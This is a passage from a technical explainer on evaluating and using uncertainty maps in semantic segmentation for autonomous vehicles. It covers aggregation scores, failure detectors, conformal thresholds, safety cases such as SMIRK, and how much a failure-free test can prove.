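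Suppose an image contains 20,000 wrong pixels along borders and one missed pedestrian of 2,000 pixels. Two maps flag the same amount of the image:

| | Border errors flagged | Pedestrian's pixels flagged | Wrong pixels flagged in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 19,000 of 20,000 | 0 of 2,000 | 86% |
| Map B | 15,000 of 20,000 | 2,000 of 2,000 | 77% |

Map A scores 9 points higher on the test but does not flag the pedestrian. Even a map with a very good score could miss a pedestrian. If 5% of a Cityscapes image is wrong and a map flags 91.7% of the errors, about 8,700 wrong pixels remain unflagged, enough to cover four pedestrians of this size.

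None of these comparisons scores the two kinds of error separately. Mukhoti and Gal's patches help slightly. A line of errors one pixel wide fills only a quarter of a 4 by 4 patch it crosses, so the patch still counts as accurate. Wider border errors do count, however, and the score still doesn't show whether the map marked a missed object as uncertain.

#### What the results by class suggest

The closest evidence is Some and Namboodiri's per-class results. For SegFormer on Cityscapes, entropy separated right from wrong pixels best for sky (AUROC 96.6%), cars (94.6%) and vegetation (92.9%), and worst for terrain (71.2%), walls (71.5%), fences (73.9%), poles (75.7%) and riders (82.2%). The best classes are mostly more common or cover larger areas than the worst. With the larger of two DRN networks, the AUROC for riders was only 72.1%.

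These figures show that an average over all pixels can hide a low value for riders, since sky and cars contribute far more to it. But they don't isolate missed objects, because a low value for riders could come from whole riders that the network confidently labels as pedestrians, or from correctly labeled pixels with high uncertainty along the riders' outlines.

Models sometimes make confident errors over a whole surface. On ADE20K, a collection of everyday scenes with 150 classes, OneFormer's AUROC for lakes was 2.3%, so its wrong pixels almost always had lower uncertainty than its correct ones. The value is extreme and vehicles don't need the lake class, but it shows that an uncertainty map can be reversed for one class while the average AUROC over all classes stays above 50%.

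Mukhoti and Gal show a less extreme case on Cityscapes, in which their network mistakes a truck for a bus in two images. The entropy map marks many of the mislabelled pixels, but the network is still certain about more wrong patches than in two images that it labels correctly. Two examples are too few to establish how often entropy maps mark this kind of mistake. The mistake is also fairly harmless, because the planner would avoid either vehicle.

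#### How to score them separately

A developer could separate the two kinds of error using existing labels. First, they could leave out a strip of a few pixels around every annotated border and repeat the tests on the rest. They could then find every person and vehicle that the model has mostly mislabelled and count how many of them the map flags over more than half of their area. The existing labels are enough for this second calculation because Cityscapes marks people and vehicles individually.

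The strip around the borders can cover much of a small object, such as a distant pedestrian, and all of a thin pole, so leaving it out can remove some of the missed objects that the test is meant to find. The count of objects avoids this problem, but it doesn't include errors on surfaces, such as a pavement labelled as road.

Mukhoti and Gal went further and proposed judging uncertainty by whether it leads to safe driving decisions. By that standard, a map could leave most outlines unmarked and be just as useful, provided it marks the pedestrian.

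## How does an uncertainty map become a decision to trust or reject an output?

An uncertainty map of a Cityscapes image contains about 2.1 million numbers, but a vehicle can choose between only a few actions, such as driving on, slowing down or stopping. The software therefore has to condense the map into one score for a region or an image, a step called aggregation. It then acts if the score exceeds a threshold. A poor choice of aggregation method, threshold or action can lead to a bad decision even when the map is good.

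### Why the average hides a pedestrian

The usual score is the mean of all pixel values. Take a tiny map of 6 by 6 pixels, on a scale from 0 (certain) to 1, with an uncertain pedestrian in the middle of a certain road:

$$U_A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.05&0.05&0.05&0.05&0.05&0.05\\ 0.05&0.05&0.05&0.05&0.05&0.05\\ 0.05&0.05&0.90&0.90&0.05&0.05\\ 0.05&0.05&0.90&0.90&0.05&0.05\\ 0.05&0.05&0.05&0.05&0.05&0.05\\ 0.05&0.05&0.05&0.05&0.05&0.05 \end{pmatrix}$$

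Map B shows an empty road in slight haze and has the value 0.15 everywhere. These are the scores of both maps:

| Score | Map A (pedestrian) | Map B (haze) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Worst patch of 2 by 2 pixels | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Mean of all pixels above 0.5 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Average of the class means, if the model labels the pedestrian "person" | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| Average of the class means, if it labels the pedestrian "road" | 0.14 | 0.15 |
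| Share of uncertainty in areas of mixed values | 0.38 | 0 |

The mean uncertainty is slightly higher for the empty road than for the scene with the pedestrian. Averaging dilutes the pedestrian's uncertainty far more in a full-size image. If a pedestrian covers 2,000 pixels with an uncertainty of 0.90 and all other pixels have 0.05, the mean is 0.0508, compared with 0.0500 without her.

Scoring an image by its most uncertain patch instead of its mean uncertainty also has weaknesses. The score depends on the patch size. A single noisy pixel can decide it if the patch is tiny, and a very large patch gives nearly the same score as the mean. In street scenes, the most uncertain patch may also lie on the outline of a harmless car.

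A thresholded mean, which averages only the pixels above a threshold, can fall when uncertainty rises. Suppose the threshold is 0.7, one pixel has an uncertainty of 0.90 and eight have 0.65. Only the first pixel is counted, so the score is 0.90. If every value rises by 0.06, all nine pixels exceed the threshold and the score drops to 0.74.

Averaging uncertainty by class gives a few person pixels as much weight as the whole road, but it depends on the predicted labels. If the model labels a pedestrian as road, which is more dangerous than the reverse mistake, the pedestrian's pixels are averaged with the road's and barely affect the result.

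The last row of the table is a spatially aware score, which measures how much of the total uncertainty lies in areas with a certain pattern:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\sum_i u_i\,w_i}{\sum_i u_i}$$

Here $u_i$ is the uncertainty of pixel $i$, and the weight $w_i$, between 0 and 1, depends on the values in the 3 by 3 block of pixels centred on it. In the table, the weight is high where these nine values are mixed. Other versions give a high weight to edges or to clusters of similar values. Because the score is a ratio, it describes where the uncertainty lies and doesn't measure how much there is.

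### Which score works best?

*Better than Average* (Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues, 2026) compared these scores on ten pairs of familiar and unfamiliar image sets. Eight pairs contain medical or microscope images and one contains images of crops. The only road pair consists of 300 images from the computer game GTA V, on which the network was trained, and 300 from Cityscapes. The uncertainty maps show the entropy of ten dropout runs.

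They also combined 16 scores into one. The software calculates all 16 for a set of familiar images and fits a statistical distribution to the results. A new image gets a high combined score if its combination of values is unlikely under that distribution, even if some of the values are unusually low.

On the first task, recognising unfamiliar images, mean uncertainty was close to guessing in six of the ten pairs. The class-based scores and the combined score did best overall. Thresholded means did worst, and the worst-patch score was also among the weaker methods. On the second task, finding badly segmented images, the mean ranked last. The best score averaged only the most uncertain pixels, using as many pixels as the model had assigned to foreground classes.

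On the road pair, however, the mean did well at the first task, because the move from game graphics to photographs raised uncertainty across the whole image. The edge version of the spatial ratio separated the two sets even better. Uncertainty in the game images lay along sharp lines, while the maps of the photographs were blurrier, so their edge ratio was lower. An alarm that reacts only to high values would have missed the lower ratio, so the developer has to learn the normal range first.

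Guarino and colleagues conclude that no score is best for every dataset and task. For a vehicle, the mean may be adequate for changes across the entire view, such as fog, but the grid example shows why it can't reliably flag an error on a single pedestrian. The road pair doesn't test that case because it compares whole image sets.

A developer can also calculate the score only for the part of the image that shows where the vehicle is about to drive, so that uncertainty about treetops doesn't affect the score. The software should work out this area from the planned path and the camera's position rather than from the model's road label, which may be wrong.

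### Judging each segment with MetaSeg

MetaSeg scores segments, which are connected areas with the same predicted label. It adds a small second model to a finished segmentation network:

1. The software divides the label map into segments.
2. For each segment, it calculates the average uncertainty in the interior and along the border, the size, and the ratio of area to border length.
3. On hand-labelled images, it measures how well each segment overlaps with the annotated objects of the same class.
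4. The second model learns to predict this overlap from the values in step 2, or just whether there is any overlap at all.

The second model needs no labels when it runs on the road. It might predict an overlap of 80% for one "person" segment and 5% for another, and the planner could treat the 5% segment as a probable false detection. Rottmann and Reese used the same principle to look for errors in the Cityscapes labels.

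Separating each object's interior from its border keeps the uncertain outlines, which are bright on the map, from dominating the score. If a large car has an uncertain outline but a certain interior, its label is probably correct. If the interior is uncertain too, the label deserves less trust.

MetaSeg can only score segments that the network predicts. If the network labels an entire pedestrian as road, there is no pedestrian segment to score, and the surrounding road segment may still overlap almost perfectly with the real road. A vehicle would need another method, such as a detector for unknown objects or a second sensor, to find the pedestrian.

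### FSNet: a separate failure detector

In *FSNet*, Rahman, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2021) trained a second neural network to detect mislabeled pixels directly. It receives the camera image, the logits, the softmax confidence, the entropy, the predicted labels and internal features of the segmentation network. It outputs a map of the estimated probability that each pixel's label is wrong.

This detector learns from ordinary labelled images. Its target is 1 at each pixel where the predicted class differs from the annotated one, and 0 everywhere else. Because wrong pixels are rarer, the loss gives them extra weight. Training both networks together from the start didn't work, so the researchers instead trained the segmentation network alone for 20,000 steps and then both networks together for 10,000.

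Training used Cityscapes, and testing also included BDD100K and Mapillary. The table shows average precision (AP) and AUROC for detecting DeepLabV2's errors. SynthCP is an earlier method based on regenerated images.

| Method (AP / AUROC) | Cityscapes | BDD100K | Mapillary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 48.5% / 92.3% | 54.7% / 76.3% | 48.0% / 79.3% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 47.9% / 92.2% | 38.3% / 66.3% | 47.4% / 78.5% |
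| SynthCP | 50.0% / 93.0% | 53.6% / 75.7% | 49.5% / 79.6% |
| FSNet | 57.8% / 94.0% | 71.8% / 86.9% | 63.2% / 89.0% |

FSNet's lead was largest on the unfamiliar datasets. From Cityscapes to BDD100K, its AUROC, which doesn't depend on the number of mistakes, fell by 7 points. Its AP rose, but that doesn't show the detector worked better, because the segmentation network made more mistakes on BDD100K, which makes it easier for an alarm to be right.

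These results come from weak segmentation networks. DeepLabV2 reached an mIoU of only 33% on Cityscapes in this experiment, so the detector had many errors to learn from. A current model labels its training images almost perfectly, and the few remaining errors may not resemble the ones it makes at night. Other developers therefore train failure detectors on held-out images, which leaves fewer for the segmentation network.

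A failure detector like FSNet can serve as a runtime monitor, but FSNet isn't independent of the network it checks. It uses that network's features, so misleading features can cause errors in both.

### Learning to reject errors from unlabelled images

A manufacturer can record thousands of images in a new region without labelling any. *Mitigating Distributional Shift in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation from Unlabelled Data* (Williams, De Martini and colleagues, 2024) uses unlabelled images like these to teach a network which of its predicted labels to reject.

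The network stores a typical feature vector for each class, calculated from labelled images. It gives a new pixel the class whose vector is most similar to the pixel's own features. If even the best similarity is below a threshold $\gamma$, it rejects the pixel. This takes a single run. The training works as follows:

1. The software makes two versions of an unlabelled image, with different colours and different crops, and segments both.
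2. It counts the pixels that receive the same class in both versions. Suppose these are 70%.
3. It sets $\gamma$ so that the network accepts 70% of the pixels, namely those with the highest similarity.
4. It trains the network to label the accepted pixels even more consistently, and leaves the rejected ones alone.

An additional loss keeps the features spread out. Without it, training would move all features close to a few class vectors, which would make the network's labels consistent but wrong.

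Williams and colleagues tested the method in London, the New Forest (a rural area in southern England) and the Scottish Highlands. They hand-labelled more than 700 test images. Any label the model gave to an object outside the Cityscapes classes, such as a horse, counted as an error. The table shows the AUROC for separating the model's correct labels from its wrong ones when the labelled training images came from either Cityscapes or the more varied BDD100K. The ensemble, dropout and softmax baselines did not use the unlabelled images.

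| Method | Cityscapes: London | Cityscapes: New Forest | Cityscapes: Scotland | BDD100K: London | BDD100K: New Forest | BDD100K: Scotland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 72.3% | 68.6% | 67.4% | 82.5% | 81.9% | 81.0% |
| Dropout, entropy | 72.7% | 73.9% | 73.5% | 83.4% | 84.1% | 82.2% |
| Ensemble of ten, entropy | 60.3% | 62.9% | 60.8% | 78.5% | 85.4% | 86.6% |
| New method | 89.5% | 88.0% | 77.6% | 88.9% | 87.6% | 83.3% |
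| New method, trained on London first | – | 88.0% | 85.9% | – | 88.2% | 85.5% |

With Cityscapes labels, the new method was far better than the others. In Scotland, where the scenes differed most from Cityscapes, it needed the London images as an intermediate step. With BDD100K labels, its lead shrank, and the ensemble was slightly better in Scotland. Switching from Cityscapes to BDD100K raised the ensemble's AUROC there by 26 points, more than any change of method did. A manufacturer should therefore check whether more varied labelled images would help before adding a special training method.

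At its best threshold in London, the network accepted correct labels on 62.5% of all pixels and rejected wrong ones on another 20.5%. The remaining 17% were wrong labels it accepted or correct labels it rejected. Like other methods that look for disagreement, this one can't detect an error that the network makes consistently.

### Conformal prediction: a threshold with a guarantee

The methods so far produce a score but leave open where to set the threshold. Conformal prediction derives it from an error rate that the developer chooses. In its basic form, the result for each pixel is a set of possible classes:

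1. The developer sets aside $n$ labelled images that the network hasn't seen, and draws one random pixel from each.
2. For each pixel, the software calculates $s = 1 - p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gave to the annotated class. A high value means that the network considered the correct class unlikely.
3. The developer chooses a tolerated error rate $\alpha$. The software sorts the values of $s$ and takes the one at position $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counting from the smallest. This is the threshold $q$.
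4. For a new pixel, the output contains every class with a probability of at least $1 - q$.

Suppose nine held-out pixels have the values 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.15, 0.40, 0.75 and 0.95, and the tolerated error rate is 20%. Then $k = 10 \times 0.8 = 8$, and $q$ is 0.75. Every class with a probability of at least 25% goes into the set:

| Road | Pavement | Person | Set of possible classes |
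|---|---|---|---|
| 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% | Road |
| 50% | 48% | 2% | Road, pavement |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | Road, pavement, person |

A cautious planner could drive over pixels whose set contains only road and treat any set that includes "person" as a possible pedestrian.

The guarantee is that the set $S(x)$ contains the correct class $y$ with at least the chosen probability:

$$P\bigl(y \in S(x)\bigr) \geq 1 - \alpha$$

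If the new pixel comes from the same source as the nine held-out ones, its value of $s$ is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the joint ranking. It therefore has at least an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest, in which case the set includes the correct class. This holds even if the network is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, though a poor network produces larger sets.

The examples must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the held-out and new ones must not change their statistical properties. The example uses only one pixel per image to meet this condition. Neighbouring pixels share the same objects and light, so a million pixels from 50 images are much weaker evidence than one pixel from each of a million images.

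The guarantee is also an average over all pixels. If people cover 0.5% of the pixels, a system with a tolerated error rate of 5% could leave the correct class out of the set for every one of those pixels and still meet the guarantee. Separate thresholds for each class reduce this problem.

#### What a domain shift does to the guarantee

A threshold computed from daytime images does not guarantee the chosen error rate at night. Suppose the network gives a wet wall a 98% probability of being road and only 1% of being building, the correct class. The prediction set then contains only road, so the planner receives no warning. If $s$ exceeds 0.75 for 40% of the night pixels, the error rate is 40% rather than the 20% the developer chose.

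Calibrating on labelled night images would restore the guarantee for similar night scenes, probably with larger prediction sets. The vehicle would then need a way to select the right threshold for the conditions. The problem is more basic for an unknown object, because no set of known classes can contain the correct class.

### Risk control on streets in Lisbon

*Model-Agnostic Uncertainty-Aware Semantic Segmentation with Conformal Risk Guarantees for Scene Understanding* (2026) describes a version that accepts or rejects each label instead of producing a set. The researchers recorded street scenes in Lisbon with cameras on bicycles and used three classes: path, obstacle and background. They fine-tuned DINOv2, Mask2Former and SegFormer as evidential networks and calculated aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

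For each predicted class $c$, the software looks at the held-out pixels with that label and finds the highest uncertainty threshold $\tau_c$ at which the error rate among accepted pixels stays within the target:

$$\tau_c = \max\{\tau : \text{error rate of pixels labelled } c \text{ with } u \leq \tau \text{ is at most } \alpha\}$$

The method accepts a label only if both kinds of uncertainty are low enough. The thresholds depend on the predicted class because the vehicle doesn't know the true one.

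With a target error rate of 1%, DINOv2 kept 98% of its path labels, and 0.5% of those were wrong. It kept only 67% of its obstacle labels, and 37% of those were wrong. These figures don't fit the study's accuracy results. Before any rejection, 5% of the path labels and 16% of the obstacle labels were wrong. Rejecting 2% of the path labels could lower their error rate to 2.6% at best, and rejecting a third of the obstacle labels could raise theirs to 24% at worst. The two sets of results must count pixels or errors differently, so the study is more useful as a description of the procedure than as evidence that it controls the risk.

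The Lisbon labels are another weakness. Two other networks and a colour filter generated them, and people checked only a sample. A model can therefore score well by repeating the mistakes of those networks.

The developers repeated the test on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, with the classes person, car, bus and background. At a target of 1%, DINOv2 kept a quarter of its person labels, and 8% of those it kept were wrong. Outdated thresholds from Lisbon can't have caused these errors, because the Lisbon images have no person class. The developers warn that the guarantee doesn't carry over to new conditions, and recommend checking the risk for each class and recalibrating regularly.

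### Missed errors and needless stops

A conformal threshold limits how often accepted labels are wrong, but the developer still has to decide how many errors are tolerable. A lower uncertainty threshold catches more errors and raises more false alarms. Suppose a monitor checks ten images per second, or 36,000 in an hour of almost entirely harmless driving:

| Uncertainty threshold | Dangerous images caught | Harmless images that raise an alarm | False alarms per hour |
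|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 1% | 360 |
| Medium | 80% | 0.1% | 36 |
| High | 60% | 0.01% | 3.6 |

Even a false alarm rate of 0.1% would be intolerable if the vehicle braked at every alarm. The software can wait for three alarms in a row before braking, which filters out brief noise, but at 50 km/h the car travels another 2.8 metres between the first and third images. Waiting doesn't help against a shadow or reflection that lasts for seconds.

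Williams and colleagues argue that a confident error is usually worse than needless doubt, because accidents happen when a vehicle acts on a wrong label, while too much caution only makes it inefficient. They therefore also report a score that gives more weight to avoiding accepted errors. But they note that the two mistakes can matter about equally if later steps filter the labels, as when a mapping system combines many views of the same place. In traffic, too much caution can also cause rear-end collisions.

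If the monitor's score is a calibrated probability $p$ that the vehicle is about to make a dangerous mistake, the costs determine the threshold. Acting is worthwhile if

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{action}}}{C_{\text{action}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

where $C_{\text{action}}$ is the cost of acting without need and $C_{\text{miss}}$ is the cost of ignoring a real danger. Suppose the second is 1,000, needless slowing costs 1 and a needless stop costs 50. The vehicle should then slow down from a probability of 0.1% and stop from 4.8%. This assumes that each action fully prevents the harm, which slowing often doesn't. But it shows why one threshold for every response makes little sense. It also shows why calibration matters here: a monitor that reports 0.05% when the true probability is 5% would trigger neither action.

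### What can follow an alarm

**Slowing down** is the mildest response. With a deceleration of 7 m/s², a car needs about 14 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only 5 metres from 30 km/h. Slowing also gives the camera time to capture more images, in which a distant shape may become recognisable. It isn't enough if the danger remains. A Waymo vehicle slowed for floodwater and then drove into it.

Another sensor can resolve some of the uncertainty. If the camera model's label is uncertain where a pallet lies on the road, lidar can detect that something there rises above the surface. Lidar is less useful for telling whether a flat, dark area is asphalt or deep water. Dense fog impairs both cameras and lidar, so the two can also fail together.

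Handing control to the driver works only if the driver is attentive and has enough time. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 70 metres in the five seconds a driver might need to understand the situation. In the Tesla crashes under investigation, the warning came immediately before the collision or not at all. A handover is better suited to an alarm about gradually worsening visibility than to one about a pedestrian 20 metres ahead.

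Stopping is the last resort for a vehicle without a driver. Stopping at the kerb is usually safe, but stopping in a motorway lane or on a level crossing can create a new danger. The vehicle may also have to find a place to stop using the same uncertain perception. Uncertainty about one object may require immediate braking, whereas uncertainty about the whole scene may allow time to pull off the road at low speed.

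### Should uncertainty be judged by its decisions?

Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, argues that researchers put too much effort into estimating uncertainty and too little into the rule that uses the estimates. He proposes judging both together by the decisions they produce. His evidence comes from retinal photographs, in which a network must find blood vessels and can pass doubtful pixels to a human reviewer.

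He compared two sources of uncertainty, dropout with 30 runs and test-time augmentation with six versions of the image, under three rules. The first uses one threshold for all images. The second passes on the most uncertain quarter of each image. The third multiplies the uncertainty $u$ by a factor that is high when the vessel probability $p$ is close to 50%:

$$s = u\,(1 - c), \qquad c = 2\,|p - 0.5|$$

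These are the results on 20 test images. Each cell gives the reduction in the error rate of the accepted pixels and, in brackets, the share of pixels passed on:

| Rule | Dropout | Test-time augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 26.5% (33.4%) | 55.1% (13.2%) |
| Most uncertain quarter of each image | 42.4% (25.0%) | 79.5% (25.0%) |
| Uncertainty combined with confidence | 48.8% (10.9%) | 55.1% (12.1%) |

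The dropout results support the argument because the combined rule sent a third as many pixels to review as the single threshold did, yet reduced the error rate almost twice as much, with the same network and the same maps. The evidence from test-time augmentation is weaker. The combined rule again reduced the error rate more, but it also sent nearly twice as many pixels to review, which may explain much of the difference.

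Maganti also found that temperature scaling didn't improve the decisions. With only two classes, it can't change which pixels have the lowest confidence, but with more classes it can. For example, a pixel with logits of 2, 1 and −10 has a confidence of 73%, and one with logits of 2, 0.2 and 0.2 has 75%. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 changes these to 62% and 55%, reversing their order. His two-class result therefore doesn't rule out a benefit for road scenes, which have more classes.

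Two other differences limit how far the retinal results apply to vehicles. A doctor can take a minute to review a quarter of an image, while a planner has a fraction of a second and can't ignore a quarter of the street. The retinal uncertainty also had an AUROC above 83% on images from two other clinics' collections, while entropy reached only around 60% on Cityscapes models at night.

The principle isn't specific to retinas, and Mukhoti and Gal had proposed something similar for driving in 2018. To apply it, a manufacturer could replay recorded drives with two monitors, tune both to cause the same number of needless stops per 1,000 kilometres, and count how many real hazards each would have caught in time to brake.

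## How do engineers, regulators and passengers judge whether to trust perception?

The manufacturer has to decide which test results are good enough for a segmentation model to be used in a car, and an authority has to decide whether to accept the manufacturer's reasoning. The people in the car normally see neither the results nor the reasoning, and judge the vehicle by how it drives and what its screen shows.

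### What perception engineers specify and what they lack

Between December 2021 and April 2022, Swedish researchers held seven group interviews with 19 people from five automotive companies, including machine learning engineers, product owners and a safety engineer. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) analyses what the interviewees said about requirements, and *Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023) covers what they said about data and labels.

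Developers of conventional vehicle software break a general goal into smaller requirements until they can test each component against its own requirement. One interviewee starts from the goal that a car should hit an object no more than once in a billion hours, and divides that limit among the system's parts. Breaking down requirements this way is very difficult for learned components. Engineers can often estimate how accurate perception must be for a given function, but not how precise the training labels must be to achieve that accuracy.

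The interviewees also did not agree on what score would be sufficient. One asked whether recognising 99% of objects would be enough, or whether a model that finds every object would be acceptable if half of its detections were false. They could not reveal their companies' target values because these were confidential, so the interviews don't show which error rates manufacturers accept in practice.

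Many engineers work with scenarios and the operational design domain instead of writing a complete list of requirements in advance. They start with rough requirements, test them in simulation and on the road, and refine them. If the model is weak in snow or at night, they add training images from those conditions. Knowing when to stop is difficult. One interviewee could count the children in a dataset but did not know how to measure whether they were varied enough.

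#### Consistent labels before precise outlines

Heyn and colleagues presented their findings at a workshop, where 25 people from the industry voted on the most important problems. Among labelling problems, consistency between annotators received the most votes, though only about five of 31, and the precision of outlines received none. One interviewee said that an outline two pixels off mattered less than the same type of object having different classes in different images, which happened because hundreds of annotators had interpreted the instructions differently.

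Pixel-based scores don't reflect this priority, because they weight all errors equally.

The same interviews describe a team that looks for images on which its model is uncertain and selects similar ones for training. The uncertainty estimates don't need to be very accurate for this purpose, because a false alarm only means that the team labels an image unnecessarily, whereas on the road it could cause an emergency stop.

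#### Monitors without a clear threshold

For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), Heyn, Knauss and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners and researchers who work on critical systems, most of them in the automotive field. Five had trouble defining what a runtime monitor should measure and what its limits should be. One asked which confidence score would ensure a correct classification. No fixed score can do this in all conditions, because calibration worsens in bad weather.

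Four interviewees could see only a model's inputs and outputs, and in one case the supplier refused to disclose more. A manufacturer in this position can't use a failure detector like FSNet, which requires access to the segmentation network's internal features.

Monitors also need computing power, which is scarce in a car, and they reject some correct detections. One interviewee objected to shifting all responsibility for safety from the model to the monitor, and wanted engineers to assess the two together.

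#### What persuades them

Redundancy is one reason to trust perception. An interviewee described giving several sensors and algorithms the same task, so that they are unlikely to all miss the same pedestrian. This also makes the requirement for each component more realistic.

Trust in perception also depends on documentation. Manufacturers buy much of their software from suppliers, and one interviewee said that a manufacturer can't rely on a supplier's assurance alone. It must be able to show which data the supplier used and how the supplier developed the model, partly in case of a lawsuit. These records are of limited help in finding the cause of a problem, because when a vehicle misses its targets, engineers often can't tell whether one module failed or two modules interacted badly.

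#### Interviews from 2024 and 2025

Newer interviews suggest that the problems with data persist. For *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes in Europe and identified 18 recurring types of labelling error. One expert said that most datasets show sunny conditions, and another said that labelling instructions can't cover unforeseen situations. Annotators were unsure, for example, whether a pedestrian on a scooter was relevant, and they repeated such mistakes when they got no feedback during the work.

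Safety evidence can also become outdated. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) conducted 16 interviews between March and June 2025 and found that companies change models and sensors faster than they update requirements and repeat tests. A new camera with a different field of view, for instance, requires recalibrating the software that combines its data with lidar data. If the company postpones this or retrains the model without repeating the tests, its safety evidence applies to an earlier version of the vehicle.

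Most of these interviewees work in Sweden or elsewhere in Europe, and the researchers found many of them through existing contacts. Their answers show where engineers see gaps, but not how often those gaps lead to failures on the road.

### SMIRK: a safety case from claim to test result

A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. It consists of a claim, evidence for the claim, and an argument connecting the two. For example, a company might claim that its model finds pedestrians on dry roads in daylight and offer a test result as evidence. The company must then argue that the test images represent those roads and that the pass mark is strict enough.

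*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the learned part of SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. Its developers warn against using it in a real vehicle. Its camera model draws boxes around pedestrians instead of labelling every pixel, but a safety case for a segmentation model would need the same steps. The developers followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York that prescribes 34 documents.

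SMIRK's operational design domain is deliberately small. It covers driving on a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, at no more than 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is always upright.

The chain runs as follows:

1. **Top claim.** SMIRK brakes if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.
2. **Hazards.** It could miss a pedestrian, or brake for something that is not a pedestrian. The developers consider a driver able to make up for the first error by braking, but hardly able to counteract the second.
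3. **Claims about the learned component.** When the radar reports an object less than four seconds from a collision, the component must recognise it if it is a pedestrian. It must also reject objects unlike those in its training data.
4. **Pass marks.** The developers turn these claims into numbers, such as a miss rate of at most 7% within 50 metres.
5. **Data.** They generate images that cover the whole domain, with pedestrians at different distances, speeds and angles. Three simulated people and two geometric shapes appear only in the final test.
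6. **Evidence.** They run the finished component on these unseen images and compare the results with the pass marks.

The component consists of the pedestrian detector and an anomaly detector, which rejects detections that don't resemble the training images. In the final test, 158,066 images showed a scene within 80 metres of the car. These are the results, with some of the percentages calculated from the published counts:

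| Requirement | Pass mark | Pedestrian detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.2% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images, within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Sequences of five images with more than one miss | At most 1% in the requirement, 3% in the test | – | 2.3% |

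The component fails the requirement on false detections without the anomaly detector. Adding the detector cuts false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23, but raises missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. Judging by the counts, all the additional misses happened within 50 metres of the car, where braking is most urgent. The 7% pass mark is loose enough to permit them.

One reason for the trade-off, according to the hazard analysis, is that the driver can still brake for a pedestrian that SMIRK misses. This reasoning would not apply to a driverless vehicle.

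In the last row, the limit applied differs from the written requirement. Under that requirement, 99% of sequences must contain no more than one miss, so only 1% may contain more. Borg and colleagues apply a limit of 3% and report that the component passes, but its result of 2.3% fails the requirement as written.

The pass marks are less well justified than the test itself. The developers took the 93% from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance and then checked it in simulated driving. They also concede that a simulator is a poor source of harmless objects. SMIRK learned to reject cubes and pyramids, which is little evidence that it would reject road signs, dogs or shadows. Outsiders can examine these weaknesses only because the developers published every step of their argument.

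### What can a test without failures prove?

Suppose a model passes a test on $n$ independent images without a single failure. A failure could be any error the developer defines in advance, such as overlooking a pedestrian within braking distance. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of such a perfect result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this probability has dropped to 5%:

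$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

| Independent images, no failures | Failure rate the test can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 500 | 1 in 167 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Cityscapes has 500 validation images. A model that found every nearby pedestrian in all of them might still miss the pedestrian in as many as one in 167 similar scenes. A taxi in a city centre could pass 167 people within an hour. If the model failed on one of the 500 images, its miss rate might be as high as about one in 105.

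Any such test is far too short to check the goal of one collision per billion hours. For direct evidence of meeting it, a manufacturer would need three billion hours of driving without a collision, which would take 1,000 cars more than 340 years of driving day and night.

A strong reason for redundancy is that it can reduce the testing needed. If two detectors each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both miss the same one only once in a million cases. The manufacturer could then test each detector with about 3,000 images instead of testing the pair with three million. But this works only if the errors are independent, which requires separate evidence, even for a camera and a lidar.

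#### Why neighbouring frames count for less

Two video frames taken a tenth of a second apart show the same pedestrian, in the same coat and the same light. If the model recognises her in the first, it will probably recognise her in the second, so the second adds little evidence. For clips of $m$ frames each, a common approximation for the number of independent images is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,\rho}$$

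Here $\rho$ describes how strongly the results within a clip agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If 500 images consist of 50 clips with 10 frames each, and $\rho$ is 0.8, they provide about as much information as 61 independent images. Even with no failures among them, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 20.

SMIRK's final test shows how large the effect can be. Its 202,712 images with pedestrians come from 1,848 scripted scenarios, 616 for each of three simulated people. The simulator recorded ten frames per second, so each scenario supplied about 110 images. If the detector had made no mistakes, the number of images would suggest a failure rate below one in 67,000, while counting each scenario once would suggest a rate below one in 616. The test has a sample of only three people for judging whether the detector recognises people of different appearance.

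CamVid's test frames, from only two drives, have the same weakness. Cityscapes avoids much of it by spreading its images over several cities.

The bound also assumes that the developers did not use the test images to improve the model. If they try 20 versions on those images and keep the one that scores best, its score is partly luck. AMLAS therefore requires a final set of images that did not influence training. Even then, the bound covers only the conditions in those images, so 30,000 daytime scenes provide no bound for night scenes.

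### What do standards and approval rules require?

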